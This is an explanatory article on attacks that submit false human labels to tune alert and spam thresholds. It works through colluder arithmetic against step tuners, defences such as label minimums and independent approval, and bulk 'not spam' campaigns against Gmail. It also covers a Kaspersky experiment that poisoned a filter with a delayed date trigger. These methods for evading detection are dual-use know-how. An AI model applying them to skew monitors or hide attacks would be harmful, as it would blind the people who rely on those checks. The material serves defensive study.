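# Adversarial manipulation of human feedback used to tune automated decision thresholds

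## How human feedback sets a threshold, and what false labels can do

Adversarial manipulation of human feedback is the deliberate submission of false judgements to an automated system that uses people's judgements to adjust itself. The systems discussed here give each item a numerical score and act when the score reaches a threshold. For example, a mail service moves a message to the spam folder, or a monitoring tool sends an alert to a security analyst. People then label the action with a judgement such as "false alarm", "useful" or "not spam", and a procedure called the tuner uses the collected labels to set a new threshold. Anyone who supplies labels therefore has some influence over when the system acts, and an attacker can submit false ones to try to stop it from acting or make it act so often that people ignore it. Security researchers call this kind of attack poisoning, which means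 corrupting the data from which a system learns or takes its settings.

### Score, threshold and the two errors

A company might use a tool that scores each login between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a break-in. If the threshold is 0.8, a login at four in the morning from a new country might score 0.85 and raise an alert. If the employee was only travelling, the alert is a false alarm, meaning the system acted on an item that did not warrant it. A thief's login with a stolen password during office hours might score 0.6 and raise no alert, which is a miss.

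The system acts on an item with score *s* when *s* ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*, use this rule to decide which security alerts reach an analyst. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, use it in an assistant that listens to a conversation and decides at each pause whether to offer its wearer a short hint.

With the scores held fixed, raising θ can only switch actions off and lowering it can only switch them on, so reducing false alarms means more misses. Talukder and Haque scored 28,058 pauses in their test data, of which 3,356 called for a hint. At a threshold of 0.60, one of their scoring models fired at 3.5% of the pauses that needed no hint and missed 16% of those that did. Raising the threshold to 0.68 cut false alarms to 2% and increased misses to about 26%, which removed roughly 370 needless interruptions and lost roughly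 320 wanted hints. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm from the assistant interrupts a conversation, while a miss leaves the wearer no worse off than without the device. At a bank or a hospital network, a miss can do far more harm than an interruption.

### Why most alerts are false

When the events a detector looks for are rare, most of its alerts are usually false, even if the detector is good. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives an example in which 1% of network traffic consists of attacks and a detector classifies both attacks and valid connections correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 connections, 10 are attacks, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 valid connections, so 99 of its 108 alerts, or about 92%, are false.

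Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, put the point in general form with Bayes' theorem. If *I* stands for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)].

Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so P(I), the share of records that come from intrusions, is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would still respond to them at that point. Harmless records are so much more common that the false alarm rate dominates the other terms in the formula.

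His installation was hypothetical, but later measurements support his conclusion. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Over four years, its network monitor produced 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day for a team of nine. Of these, 0.01% were connected to a successful attack and at least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the alert correctly detected the activity it was built to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The data come from a single centre with an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues warn that other centres may differ.

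Nearly every honest label on a security alert will be some version of "false alarm", so a dishonest "false alarm" doesn't stand out. Few labels confirm a real attack, so if a handful of real attacks are mislabelled, anyone tuning a threshold from the labels loses much of the evidence that the alerts are worth having.

### Two kinds of tuner

In practice, a threshold that is set once does not keep giving the same result. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a threshold fixed in advance to allow ten false alarms a day. Most of the detectors that combine several signals averaged between 8.7 and 9.4, but two detectors averaged about 11, and some test environments exceeded the limit even where the average did not. The problem is worse when the scoring model is replaced. Talukder and Haque found that the threshold giving a 2% false alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to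 0.725 across six models trained for the same task. Someone therefore has to reset the threshold, and the obvious data to use is feedback from users and analysts on past alerts.

One kind of tuner, the batch tuner, recomputes the threshold every week or every month from a fresh batch of labelled items, the calibration set. The operator chooses a tolerable false alarm rate α, and the tuner returns the lowest threshold at which no more than a share α of the items labelled harmless would trigger an action. Ndichu and Ozawa do this calculation once, before their system goes live, with α at 0.1%, which allows 1,000 false alerts per million harmless events. Where only alerts are labelled, the tuner cannot compute the rate among all harmless items and has to use a substitute, such as the share of alerts that people marked "useful".

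The other kind moves the threshold by a fixed step when complaints pass a trigger. If at least *k* people mark alerts "false alarm" within a week, θ goes up by δ; if enough people report missed items, θ goes down by δ. This method needs only a counter and no calibration set. Google describes a similar method in its account of Tricorder, a platform that runs automated checks on programmers' code and posts warnings during code review. Each warning has a "Not useful" button. The Tricorder team tracks which groups of checks draw many such clicks compared with how often reviewers ask for a fix, and switches a group off if its maintainers do not bring the rate down. Switching a group off is the largest possible step, and people decide when to take it. The whole platform received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day across more than 100 groups of checks, so the average group drew two or three, a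 count that a few false clicks could easily change.

In security, the feedback loop from labels to thresholds is still incomplete. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and found some systems that record analysts' decisions to improve later filtering, as well as commercial products whose tuning logic is secret. They found no auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into detectors without the risk of "suppression drift or attacker-controlled blind spots".

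### Suppression and noise

Suppression means the system stops acting on items it should act on. The attacker causes this by marking true alerts "false alarm". Against a step tuner, the attacker needs enough of these labels to reach *k*. Against a batch tuner, each real attack with a false label adds a high score to the harmless group, and the tuner has to raise the threshold to get back within α. Smaller batches need fewer false labels. Two of Ndichu and Ozawa's four test settings had 1,588 harmless events for calibration, so a rate of 0.1% allows one of them above the threshold. Nobody attacked that data, but if two real attacks with the highest scores had entered it as harmless, the threshold would have had to rise above the lower-scoring of the two. With a batch of twenty labels, three colluding labellers can shift the result.

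An attacker can also cause the opposite problem, noise, in which the system acts on so many harmless items that people start to ignore it. To do this, the attacker marks harmless alerts as correctly flagged. Their high scores are then no longer counted among the harmless items, so the tuner can lower the threshold without exceeding the false-positive limit α. If the tuner instead aims to catch a given share of known attacks, the attacker can report harmless, low-scoring items as "missed", and the tuner will lower the threshold to include them.

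Both directions occur in practice. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's experience of fighting abuse, distinguishes "model skewing" from "feedback weaponization". In model skewing, attackers try to move the boundary so that their own material passes, as when spammers report spam as "not spam" in bulk. In feedback weaponization, they use feedback to get legitimate content treated as abusive. Attackers usually use feedback weaponization against one victim, such as a competitor, and noise to damage the credibility of the whole system, but the false labels err in the same direction.

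Noise does its damage by affecting how people respond to alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts an earlier study in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer among harmless ones. In another experiment it describes, participants who had trained on alarms that were 52% real later caught more threats, with fewer false alarms, than participants whose training alarms were 12% real. These simulations included far more real threats than any security centre sees, so they probably understate the problem. Yang and colleagues point to the data breach at the retailer Target, where alerts went off in time but the security team did not act on them. Ndichu and colleagues note that overloaded analysts resort to blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alerts. An attacker who provokes such a rule achieves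 suppression without marking any true alert as false.

### The labels that never arrive

Analysts label only the alerts they see, so a login that scored 0.6 and raised no alert gets no label. This makes defending against suppression very different from defending against noise.

Suppose false labels have pushed the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Real attacks that score 0.85 now produce no alert and therefore no label, so the next batch contains no evidence that the threshold is too high. The share of false alarms among the remaining alerts will usually fall, which looks like successful tuning. A batch tuner with labels only from above 0.9 can work out what would happen if it raised the threshold to 0.95, but on its own it has no data to support lowering it to 0.85.

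Some misses come to light by other routes, but very few. Yang and colleagues could match their 115 million alerts against only 11 successful attacks, identified from the centre's own forensic reports. Four of the 11 were undetectable from the network alerts because of the limits of network monitoring, not because anyone had tampered with a threshold. Ndichu and Ozawa's results show how much an aggregate figure can hide even with honest labels. On one dataset, their adapting system raised the share of important alerts it caught from 36.1% to 40.3%, but it missed 40.1% of those the unadapted version had caught, while catching 3,000 others that version had missed. They could count the losses because every event in the dataset is labelled, which is not the case in a working security centre.

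Time does not correct a badly set threshold either. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. They found that maintainers had added exceptions to quieten rules 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and estimated that 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. No attacker was involved. Maintainers add an exception because the noise is bothering them that day, and no one has a comparable reason to go back and remove it. A threshold is a single number and easier to reverse than an exception buried in a rule, but people have no more reason to reverse it.

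When an attacker lowers the threshold to create noise, every extra false alarm reaches someone who can label it. Honest labellers who mark it "false alarm" push the threshold back up, so the attacker has to keep outvoting them. The more the attack succeeds, the more honest labels it prompts, at least until people tire of labelling.

The asymmetry is weaker where people see the items on which the system did not act. For example, someone who receives a spam message that the filter missed can report it. A team can also pay for labels below the threshold. Half the labels that Ndichu and Ozawa's system requests are for events whose scores lie nearest the threshold, on either side, and the rest are for the events with the highest scores. This provides labels just below the threshold but none further down.

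### Who attacks, and with what

The attacker considered here can only submit labels, and has no access to the code, the scores or the stored threshold. How much harm they can do depends first on who may label. In a security centre with nine staff, the attacker has to be an insider or to have taken over a staff member's account. On a public mail service, anyone with an account may label, and one person may hold many accounts. Bursztein reports an active black market in accounts and internet addresses, which he attributes largely to the limits that services place on each account. Colluding labellers, the people or accounts that submit false labels for a shared purpose, may therefore be many people or one person who has bought many accounts.

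An attacker must know, at a minimum, that labels have some effect. A better-informed attacker knows the trigger *k* or the rate α, learns which items the system acted on, and times the labels to arrive just before a tuning cycle. Bursztein advises designers to return as little information as possible to users and to delay whatever they do return. Often the attacker also produces the items, as a spammer does, and so knows which of them will need a false label.

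Wrong labels can also come from honest mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels given by tired analysts can carry systematic bias as well as random error. Analysts can also honestly disagree about benign triggers, which are correct but unimportant alerts that some call false alarms and others don't. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but shared bias does not, and it can look like a coordinated attack. Google describes a check for a Java function that accepts only one kind of placeholder in its text. Week after week, programmers mistakenly reported the check as wrong because they were using placeholders the function does not support. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the warning to state the restriction. A tuner that only counted complaints could have silenced a correct check because of these honest mistakes. Unlike these programmers, a deliberate attacker can choose which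 items to mislabel and change tactics when a defence appears, but the labels alone don't show whether they were given in bad faith.

### Three common defences

Designers who let feedback move a threshold commonly add one or more of three safeguards. A minimum label count prevents any change to the threshold until a set number of labels has arrived. Ndichu and Ozawa use a similar rule for their scoring model, retraining it only after 32 labels have arrived. A bounded update limits how far the threshold can move in one tuning cycle. With manual promotion, a proposed threshold takes effect only when a person approves it.

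## A worked example with twenty labels and three colluders

This example uses an invented company, monitoring tool and settings, simple enough to calculate the effects of these attacks and the three safeguards by hand. The tool raises an alert when an event scores 0.60 or more. Each week the tuner takes 20 labels, each on a different alert. If more than 30% of them (at least seven) are "false alarm", it raises the threshold by 0.02. If fewer than 10% are (none or one), it lowers the threshold by 0.02.

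Honest reviewers label 20% of the alerts false alarms, so this tool is much more accurate than the security detectors described earlier. On average they give four "false alarm" labels out of 20. The threshold rises at seven such labels and falls at one.

The count varies from week to week, however. If each honest label is "false alarm" with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *x* such labels among *n* is

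P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* labels from *n*. Printed tables give the running totals. In FIU's *Cumulative Binomial probabilities*, the chance of six or fewer from 20 labels at *p* = 0.2 is 91.3%, so the threshold rises by chance in about 9% of weeks. The chance of none or one is 6.9%. Over half a year the threshold therefore makes about four moves that nobody intended, slightly more of them up than down. Real labels would probably produce more, because they are not fully independent. For example, one misconfigured server can cause a run of identical false alarms.

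### Pushing the threshold up

Suppose three of the 20 labels each week come from colluding labellers who always say "false alarm", whatever the alert. The other 17 are honest. The threshold now rises if at least four of the honest labels are "false alarm", which has a 45.1% chance of happening. The threshold therefore rises almost every other week, compared with about once in eleven weeks by accident when all the labels were honest.

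The colluders also make a downward correction impossible. The tuner lowers the threshold only when there is at most one "false alarm" label, and the colluders supply three. Two colluders would be enough to block it, and even one cuts the chance of a downward move from 6.9% to 1.4%, because all 19 honest reviewers would then have to say "useful".

| Colluders among 20 labels | Chance of a rise if they say "false alarm" | Chance of a fall if they say "useful" |
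|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 | 100% | 23.4% |

### Pushing the threshold down

The right-hand column of the table shows the noise attack, in which the colluders say "useful" about everything. Three colluders raise the chance of a downward move only from about 7% to 12%, and they lower the chance of an accidental rise from 8.7% to 3.8%. This attack is weak compared with the same three people saying "false alarm".

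The difference arises because both triggers lie near the bottom of the scale, even though they are equally far from the honest average of four. A colluder replaces an honest reviewer who would have said "useful" 80% of the time, so saying "false alarm" changes the count four times in five, while saying "useful" changes it only one time in five. Three colluders therefore add 2.4 to the expected count in the suppression attack but subtract only 0.6 in the noise attack. To get below the lower trigger, they need the 17 honest reviewers to produce no more than one "false alarm" between them, and they cannot cancel anyone else's label.

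The advantage would reverse in a system whose alerts are mostly false. If honest reviewers called 80% of alerts false, and the tuner lowered the threshold when the share of "false alarm" labels fell below 70% and raised it when the share exceeded 90%, three colluders saying "useful" would lower the threshold in 45% of weeks. Three saying "false alarm" would raise it in only 12%. Most honest labels in real security tools are some version of "false alarm", so their designers should not assume that lowering the threshold to create noise is the harder attack.

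The advantage also depends on the colluders labelling whatever alerts come up. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026), a study of panels that vote on whether to accept an answer, distinguishes an attacker who holds a random share of the votes from one who can replace votes of a chosen kind. In the alerting example, the second attacker would be three colluders who recognise the real false alarms, reach them before anyone else and mark them "useful". Each of their labels replaces a "false alarm" from an honest reviewer, so the expected count drops from four to about one, and the threshold falls in 63% of weeks. Colluders who instead mark "false alarm" only on alerts that honest reviewers would have called useful raise the threshold in 59% of weeks, up from 45%. An attacker who generates the harmless events is well placed to choose alerts this way, because they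 know which alerts are false. A tool that assigns alerts to reviewers at random prevents colluders from choosing which ones they label.

### Asking for more labels

A minimum label count appears to be a good defense. If the tuner waits for 200 labels, it raises the threshold when at least 61 are "false alarm". Honest reviewers give 40 such labels on average and reach 61 by chance in about 0.03% of cycles. Three colluders among the 200 raise that rate only to about 0.1%, because they still need 58 of the 197 honest labels to be "false alarm".

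With 30 colluding labels among the 200, the threshold rises if at least 31 of the 170 honest labels are "false alarms", and on average 34 are. The threshold therefore rises in about 75% of cycles, compared with 45% when three of 20 labels were colluding, so the larger sample helps the attacker even though the colluding share is still 15%.

The reason is that a larger sample brings the observed share closer to its average, and the average includes the colluders. If they supply a share *c* of the labels and always say "false alarm", the expected share of "false alarm" labels is *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*). It reaches the trigger when

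c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.3
0.8c = 0.1
c = 0.125.

This 12.5% is the critical share. Below it, the average stays under the 30% trigger, so the count can cross the trigger only by chance, which becomes less likely with more labels. Above it, the average exceeds the trigger, and the threshold moves unless the count falls short by chance.

| Labels per cycle | No colluders | 10% colluders | 15% colluders |
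|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 28% | 45% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 20% | 75% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% | 1% | 99% |

The table gives the chance that the threshold rises in one cycle. When colluders supply 10% of the labels, a minimum label count works, but slowly, and going from 20 labels to 200 reduces their success rate only from 28% to 20%. When they supply 15%, each increase in the minimum makes the attack more reliable. With 20 labels, their success rate at 15% is a little below one half, because the expected number of labels that favor a rise is 6.4 and the threshold rises only if there are at least seven.

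Lago and colleagues derive the same kind of boundary for majority votes. They find that larger panels reduce random variation but strengthen whichever side has the majority once the attackers are included. Their case also shows how much the critical share depends on the trigger. For a trigger *t* and an honest false-alarm share *p*, the critical share is (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). If the invented tuner raised the threshold only when more than half the labels were "false alarm", the critical share would be 37.5% instead of 12.5%, but the tuner would do nothing about a tool whose alerts were 45% false. Colluders who say "useful" instead lower the expected share to 0.2(1 − *c*), which reaches the 10% trigger only when they supply half of all labels.

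Calculations about juries can make collusion look harder than it is here. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) bounds the chance that colluders fill a majority of *n* jury seats by exp[−2n(½ − p)²], where jurors are drawn at random from a pool in which a fraction *p* collude. With 10% colluders and a jury of 21, the bound is below 0.2%. The tuner with 20 labels is almost the same size, but the same share of colluders, two, raises the chance of an upward move from 9% to 28%. Part of the difference is that colluders must fill eleven jury seats themselves, whereas honest reviewers already supply most of the seven labels needed to move the tuner. Jurors also can't volunteer, but in an alerting tool where anyone on the team can click a button, a few people who click often may supply a much larger share of the labels than their share of the team.

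Three colluders can mount two very different attacks, depending on how often they can label. If each may label only once per cycle, raising the minimum from 20 labels to 200 works as a defence, because it cuts their share from 15% to 1.5%. If the tool collects 20 labels a week and they supply three of them every week, they will have supplied 30 of the 200, which is still 15%. The higher minimum does slow them down, since the tuner now acts every ten weeks instead of every week. An operator who finds that too slow might keep weekly cycles and count the latest 200 labels each time, but once that window has filled, the attackers have the 75% success rate every week. Limiting how many labels each person may contribute does more than raising the minimum total, provided that one person can't hold many accounts.

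### Twenty-six weeks of small steps

The invented tuner already bounds its updates, moving the threshold by at most 0.02 a week. This limit keeps one bad batch from doing unlimited damage, so the attackers need several weeks to move the threshold far.

With three colluders in every 20 labels, the threshold rises in 45.1% of weeks and never falls. A first estimate of the drift over 26 weeks is therefore 11.7 rises on average, which would take the threshold from 0.60 to about 0.83.

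This overstates the drift, because the honest labels change as the threshold rises. The lowest-scoring alerts disappear first and are more often false, so honest reviewers call a smaller share of the remaining alerts false. Based on UWF's *Binomial Tables*, the chance of at least four "false alarms" among 17 honest labels is 45% when honest reviewers call 20% of alerts false, 24% at 15%, 8% at 10% and 1% at 5%.

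As the threshold rises, the share of alerts that honest reviewers call false falls at a rate that depends on the tool. Suppose each step of 0.02 reduces this share by one percentage point. The first rise then takes 2.2 weeks on average, and the eighth takes 5.8. The threshold rises by about 0.09 after 13 weeks and by about 0.15 after 26 weeks, to roughly 0.75. By then honest reviewers call about 13% of alerts false.

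The critical share also changes. After three rises, the honest share is 17% and the critical share is 15.7%, so three colluders in 20 (15%) no longer exceed it. Every later rise depends partly on luck. The attackers can improve their odds by recruiting. When the honest share has fallen to 13%, a fourth colluder raises the weekly chance of a rise from 17% to 35%.

Halving the limit on each cycle's step to 0.01 reduces the drift over 26 weeks by less than half, from about 0.15 to about 0.09, because the threshold spends longer in the range where the attackers succeed most often. Neither limit caps the total drift. A rule that the threshold may never move more than 0.05 from its starting point would stop the attack at 0.65, but it would also prevent the tuner from making any larger correction that the tool needed.

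The threshold's recovery after the colluders leave depends on the lower trigger. With 20 honest labels and a false-alarm share of 13%, the threshold falls in about 25% of weeks and rises in 1%, so it starts to return. It falls because unusually few of the remaining alerts are false alarms, and the missed attacks still have no labels. Recovery slows as the honest false-alarm share climbs back. It never begins if two colluders stay behind, because their two labels are enough to block every downward move, so holding the threshold in the wrong place takes fewer colluders than moving it there.

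Lowering the threshold to create noise meets more resistance, because honest reviewers label the extra false alarms. If each step down adds a percentage point to the honest share, the three colluders who say "useful" lose their advantage when that share reaches about 23%. At that point, the threshold has roughly a 7% chance of rising each week and the same chance of falling. The colluders can hold it about three steps below where it started, near 0.54, but not much lower.

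### What an approver can tell from the labels

Under manual promotion, suppose the approver sees a proposal in which seven of this week's 20 labels were "false alarm", which is 35% and over the limit. These same labels produced the proposal, so they give the approver no independent reason to accept or refuse it. An approver who only checks that the rule was applied correctly will approve every time.

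A suspicious approver doesn't do much better with the same evidence. Under the attack, 15% of the labels are "false alarm" by design and 20% of the other 85% are honest "false alarm" labels, for an expected share of 32%. But the alerts might really have become that noisy. If honest reviewers called 32% of alerts false, the proposal would appear in 47% of weeks, compared with 45% under the attack. These rates are too close for the approver to tell the two explanations apart from the 20 labels. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the expected share is 32% under both explanations however many arrive.

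The approver needs labels from outside the process. That means drawing alerts at random and giving them to reviewers whom the colluders do not influence. If the true share is still 20%, the fresh labels will show it, apart from sampling error. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, has a formula for the number needed to tell one proportion *p₀* from another *p₁*. For a one-sided test, which asks only whether the share has gone up, it is

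N ≥ [(z₁·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants *z₁* and *z₂* set the two risks. With *z₁* = 1.645, the approver has a 5% chance of accepting the change when the true share is still 20%. With *z₂* = 0.842, there is a 20% chance of refusing it when the share really is 32%, which statisticians call 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

N ≥ [(1.645·√(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842·√(0.32 × 0.68)) / 0.12]² ≈ 76.7,

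so the approver needs 77 labels, and would accept the change if at least 22 of them said "false alarm". The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a smooth curve, and the correction that NIST gives for this increases the number to 85.

Using 20 fresh labels instead would be a weak check, even if every one were honest. To keep the risk of a wrong approval under 5%, the approver would have to require at least eight "false alarm" labels. A tool whose alerts really were 32% false would produce that many only 29% of the time, so the approver would usually refuse a change that the tool needed.

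A smaller attack is harder to detect. With two colluders in every 20 labels, the expected share of "false alarm" labels is 28%, and the approver needs 168 independent labels to tell that from 20%. The attack is slower, succeeding in 28% of weeks instead of 45%, but detecting it takes more than twice as many labels as with three colluders.

### All three together, and the cost of waiting

Suppose the company adopts all three defences. The tuner waits for 200 labels, moves the threshold by at most 0.02, and sends each change to an approver who checks 77 independent labels. Attackers who supply 15% of the labels still trigger a proposal in about 75% of cycles. But the honest share is still 20%, so the approver accepts at most 5% of those proposals, and the threshold rises in fewer than 4% of cycles. At 20 labels a week, 26 weeks contain two full cycles, so the attack probably won't move the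 threshold in that time. The bounded update alone allowed a drift of about 0.15 over the same period.

The independent labels provide most of the protection. If the approver looked only at the original 200, the attackers would get their 75%. The minimum count saves the approver time. With 20 labels a week and no attackers, chance alone produces about 4.5 upward proposals a year, and checking each one takes 77 labels. That adds roughly 350 labels a year to the 1,040 that the team already gives. With 200 labels per cycle, accidental proposals almost disappear.

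The drawback affects honest users when something changes. Suppose a software update makes the tool much noisier overnight, and honest reviewers start calling 40% of alerts false. If each step of 0.02 still lowers that share by one percentage point, the threshold needs ten steps to bring it down to 30%.

| Defences in place | Time for ten steps when nobody is attacking |
|---|---|
| Steps of 0.02, 20 labels a week | about 17 weeks on average |
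| The same, with a minimum of 200 labels | at least 100 weeks |
| The same, with 77 independent labels per step | at least 138 weeks |

The last row assumes that the independent labels arrive at the same rate of 20 a week and that the team starts collecting them only after a proposal appears. Collecting them in advance, or paying for them, would remove most of that extra time but would not shorten the 100 weeks. Without a bound on each step, a tuner that recomputed its threshold from the labels could have made the whole correction after the first batch.

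Nearly three years of excessive false alarms is long enough for reviewers to stop reading the alerts, which is what a noise attacker wants. The same rules also slow the correction of a threshold that is too high, and fewer people would notice that delay.

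## Spam filters that learn from users' reports

The tuner in the worked example changes the threshold but not the items' scores. Spam filters mostly keep the threshold fixed and let users' reports change the scores. The result for a single message is the same. A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would block a message that scores 0.95, but the message gets through if false labels raise the threshold to 0.96 or lower the score to 0.89.

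*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used reports from users in its early years. The service counted how much spam and how much legitimate mail came from each source, such as a server's internet address or a web domain, based on automatic classifiers and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It turned these counts into a reputation score for the source and immediately treated mail from sources with very low scores as spam. A "Not Spam" click therefore helped both the message the user clicked on and every later message from the same source.

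Many users rarely or never clicked either button, and those who did labelled only the filter's mistakes, so the engineers had to guess the labels of all other mail. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the engineers treat the unreported copies as legitimate, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label. Honest "Not Spam" clicks were even scarcer than spam reports, because many people hardly ever opened their spam folder to look for good mail. A spammer who could produce "Not Spam" clicks in bulk therefore had few honest ones to overcome.

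In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to control large collections of hijacked accounts, which voted "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes delayed the filter's response, so a spammer's servers could keep sending for longer. By grouping accounts into clusters, they detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate held at a provider with 100 million honest accounts, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. That may be tolerable if the provider only ignores the votes of flagged accounts, but not if it closes them.

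### The attempts on Gmail in 2017 and 2018

Bursztein's post describes a later campaign of at least four large-scale attempts, between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, to skew Gmail's classifier with bulk "not spam" reports. He attributes the tactic to some of the most advanced spammer groups but does not say whether any of the attempts let more spam through. He recommends three measures, each of which stops a different version of the attack.

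The most direct defense is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. If an account's first report counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on, an account that files 1,000 reports has the weight of about 7.5 single reports, but 1,000 accounts that file one report each still have a weight of 1,000. These limits stop a spammer with a few busy accounts but do little against someone who controls a million hijacked ones, because the colluders' share of the labels stays above the critical share even though no single account stands out.

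Bursztein also advises comparing each newly trained classifier with the one it would replace. A team can run both on the same live traffic while only the old one acts (shadow mode), try the new one on a fraction of users, or replay old mail through it. The comparison exposes an attack that changes many decisions between versions. But it measures change rather than error, so a spammer who moves the boundary slightly at each retraining may never be noticed, and a new classifier with the same skew as the old one will pass.

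A fixed reference set, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset", helps against slow drift. It contains curated attacks and normal messages that each new classifier must label accurately before it goes into service. Even after many small shifts, the classifier must pass the same test it passed before they began. However, the set protects only the kinds of mail that somebody thought to include.

### How one company got past the same checks

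Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky poisoned one of its own filters, and it tests these measures in some detail. The filter, DeepQuarantine, holds back suspicious messages until Kaspersky has had time to update its other rules. It judges messages by their technical headers and learns from verdicts that the rest of the anti-spam system issues automatically, without users having to click anything.

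The hypothetical attacker tries to get a rival company's mail quarantined by sending obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The system correctly labels these messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. The researchers added such messages to the training and test data in proportions from 0.1% to 10%. Precision (the share of the filter's spam verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of spam it caught) barely changed. But once the imitations exceeded 5% of the data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's genuine mail.

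The damage probably didn't show up in the aggregate figures because one company's mail is a tiny part of the total and because the test data contained the same imitations as the training data. A model that had learned from those imitations did well on them in testing. The poisoned model would have passed a release check based on precision and recall.

If Kaspersky trains on 100 million messages, an attack on this scale needs 5% of them, or 5 million, which its monitoring would probably notice. The researchers then gave the imitations a timestamp matching the day of the model's release, so that the model would quarantine the rival's mail on that day. This needed only 0.1% of the data. When they set the timestamp a year ahead, no test before release showed any sign of the attack. They concluded that trial runs and side-by-side comparisons could not help, because nobody knows when the trigger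 date will arrive.

Comparing two versions was difficult even without a hidden date. On large samples, standard statistical tests showed significant differences between two models trained on clean data. On small samples, the tests often showed none, because the sample might contain none of the rival's messages. The researchers settled on the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. They applied it to the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail, and used models trained on clean data from different periods to learn how much variation was normal. This test detected the poisoned models except those with the delayed trigger.

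They also questioned the other two measures. A reference set goes out of date as mail changes, and attackers can send their messages from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to avoid grouping by internet address. A tuner that changes only a threshold is easier to inspect than one that retrains the scoring model, because a reviewer can see the whole change in a single number, which can't contain a hidden date.

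### Reports aimed at other people's content

Feedback weaponization, the use of feedback against other people's content, may not require moving any general boundary. In Bursztein's example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also shows a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

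The measures against skewing are poorly suited to this attack. A cap per account does little when thousands of people each leave one rating, and there may be no retrained classifier to compare with an old one. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly. The service should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals, so that a wave of complaints alone cannot remove an app or block a sender.

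He also warns that a photo with hundreds of fake likes may belong to an innocent person, because attackers sometimes promote legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get its owner punished. A service that penalises whoever benefits from fake feedback therefore lets attackers harm innocent users.

Each extra check on whether users' reports are genuine delays the filter's response to real complaints and gives attackers more time. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a phishing campaign, which imitates a bank or another trusted sender to steal passwords, can change its source and content every hour, so a filter has to adapt quickly to relatively few examples.

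### Honest labels on crafted messages

A filter can also go wrong when every label is correct. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not label it, and the victim always correctly labeled the attack messages as spam before training on them.

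SpamBayes scores individual words (and other fragments of text) and then combines them. For a word *w* it computes

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)],

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If the training data contains as much spam as legitimate mail, this is simply the share of messages containing the word that are spam. A small adjustment pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. The filter then takes up to 150 of the words with the most extreme scores and combines them, by a standard statistical method due to Fisher, into a message score between 0 and 1.

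It has two thresholds, which users can change. By default, it labels messages that score 0.15 or less as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox.

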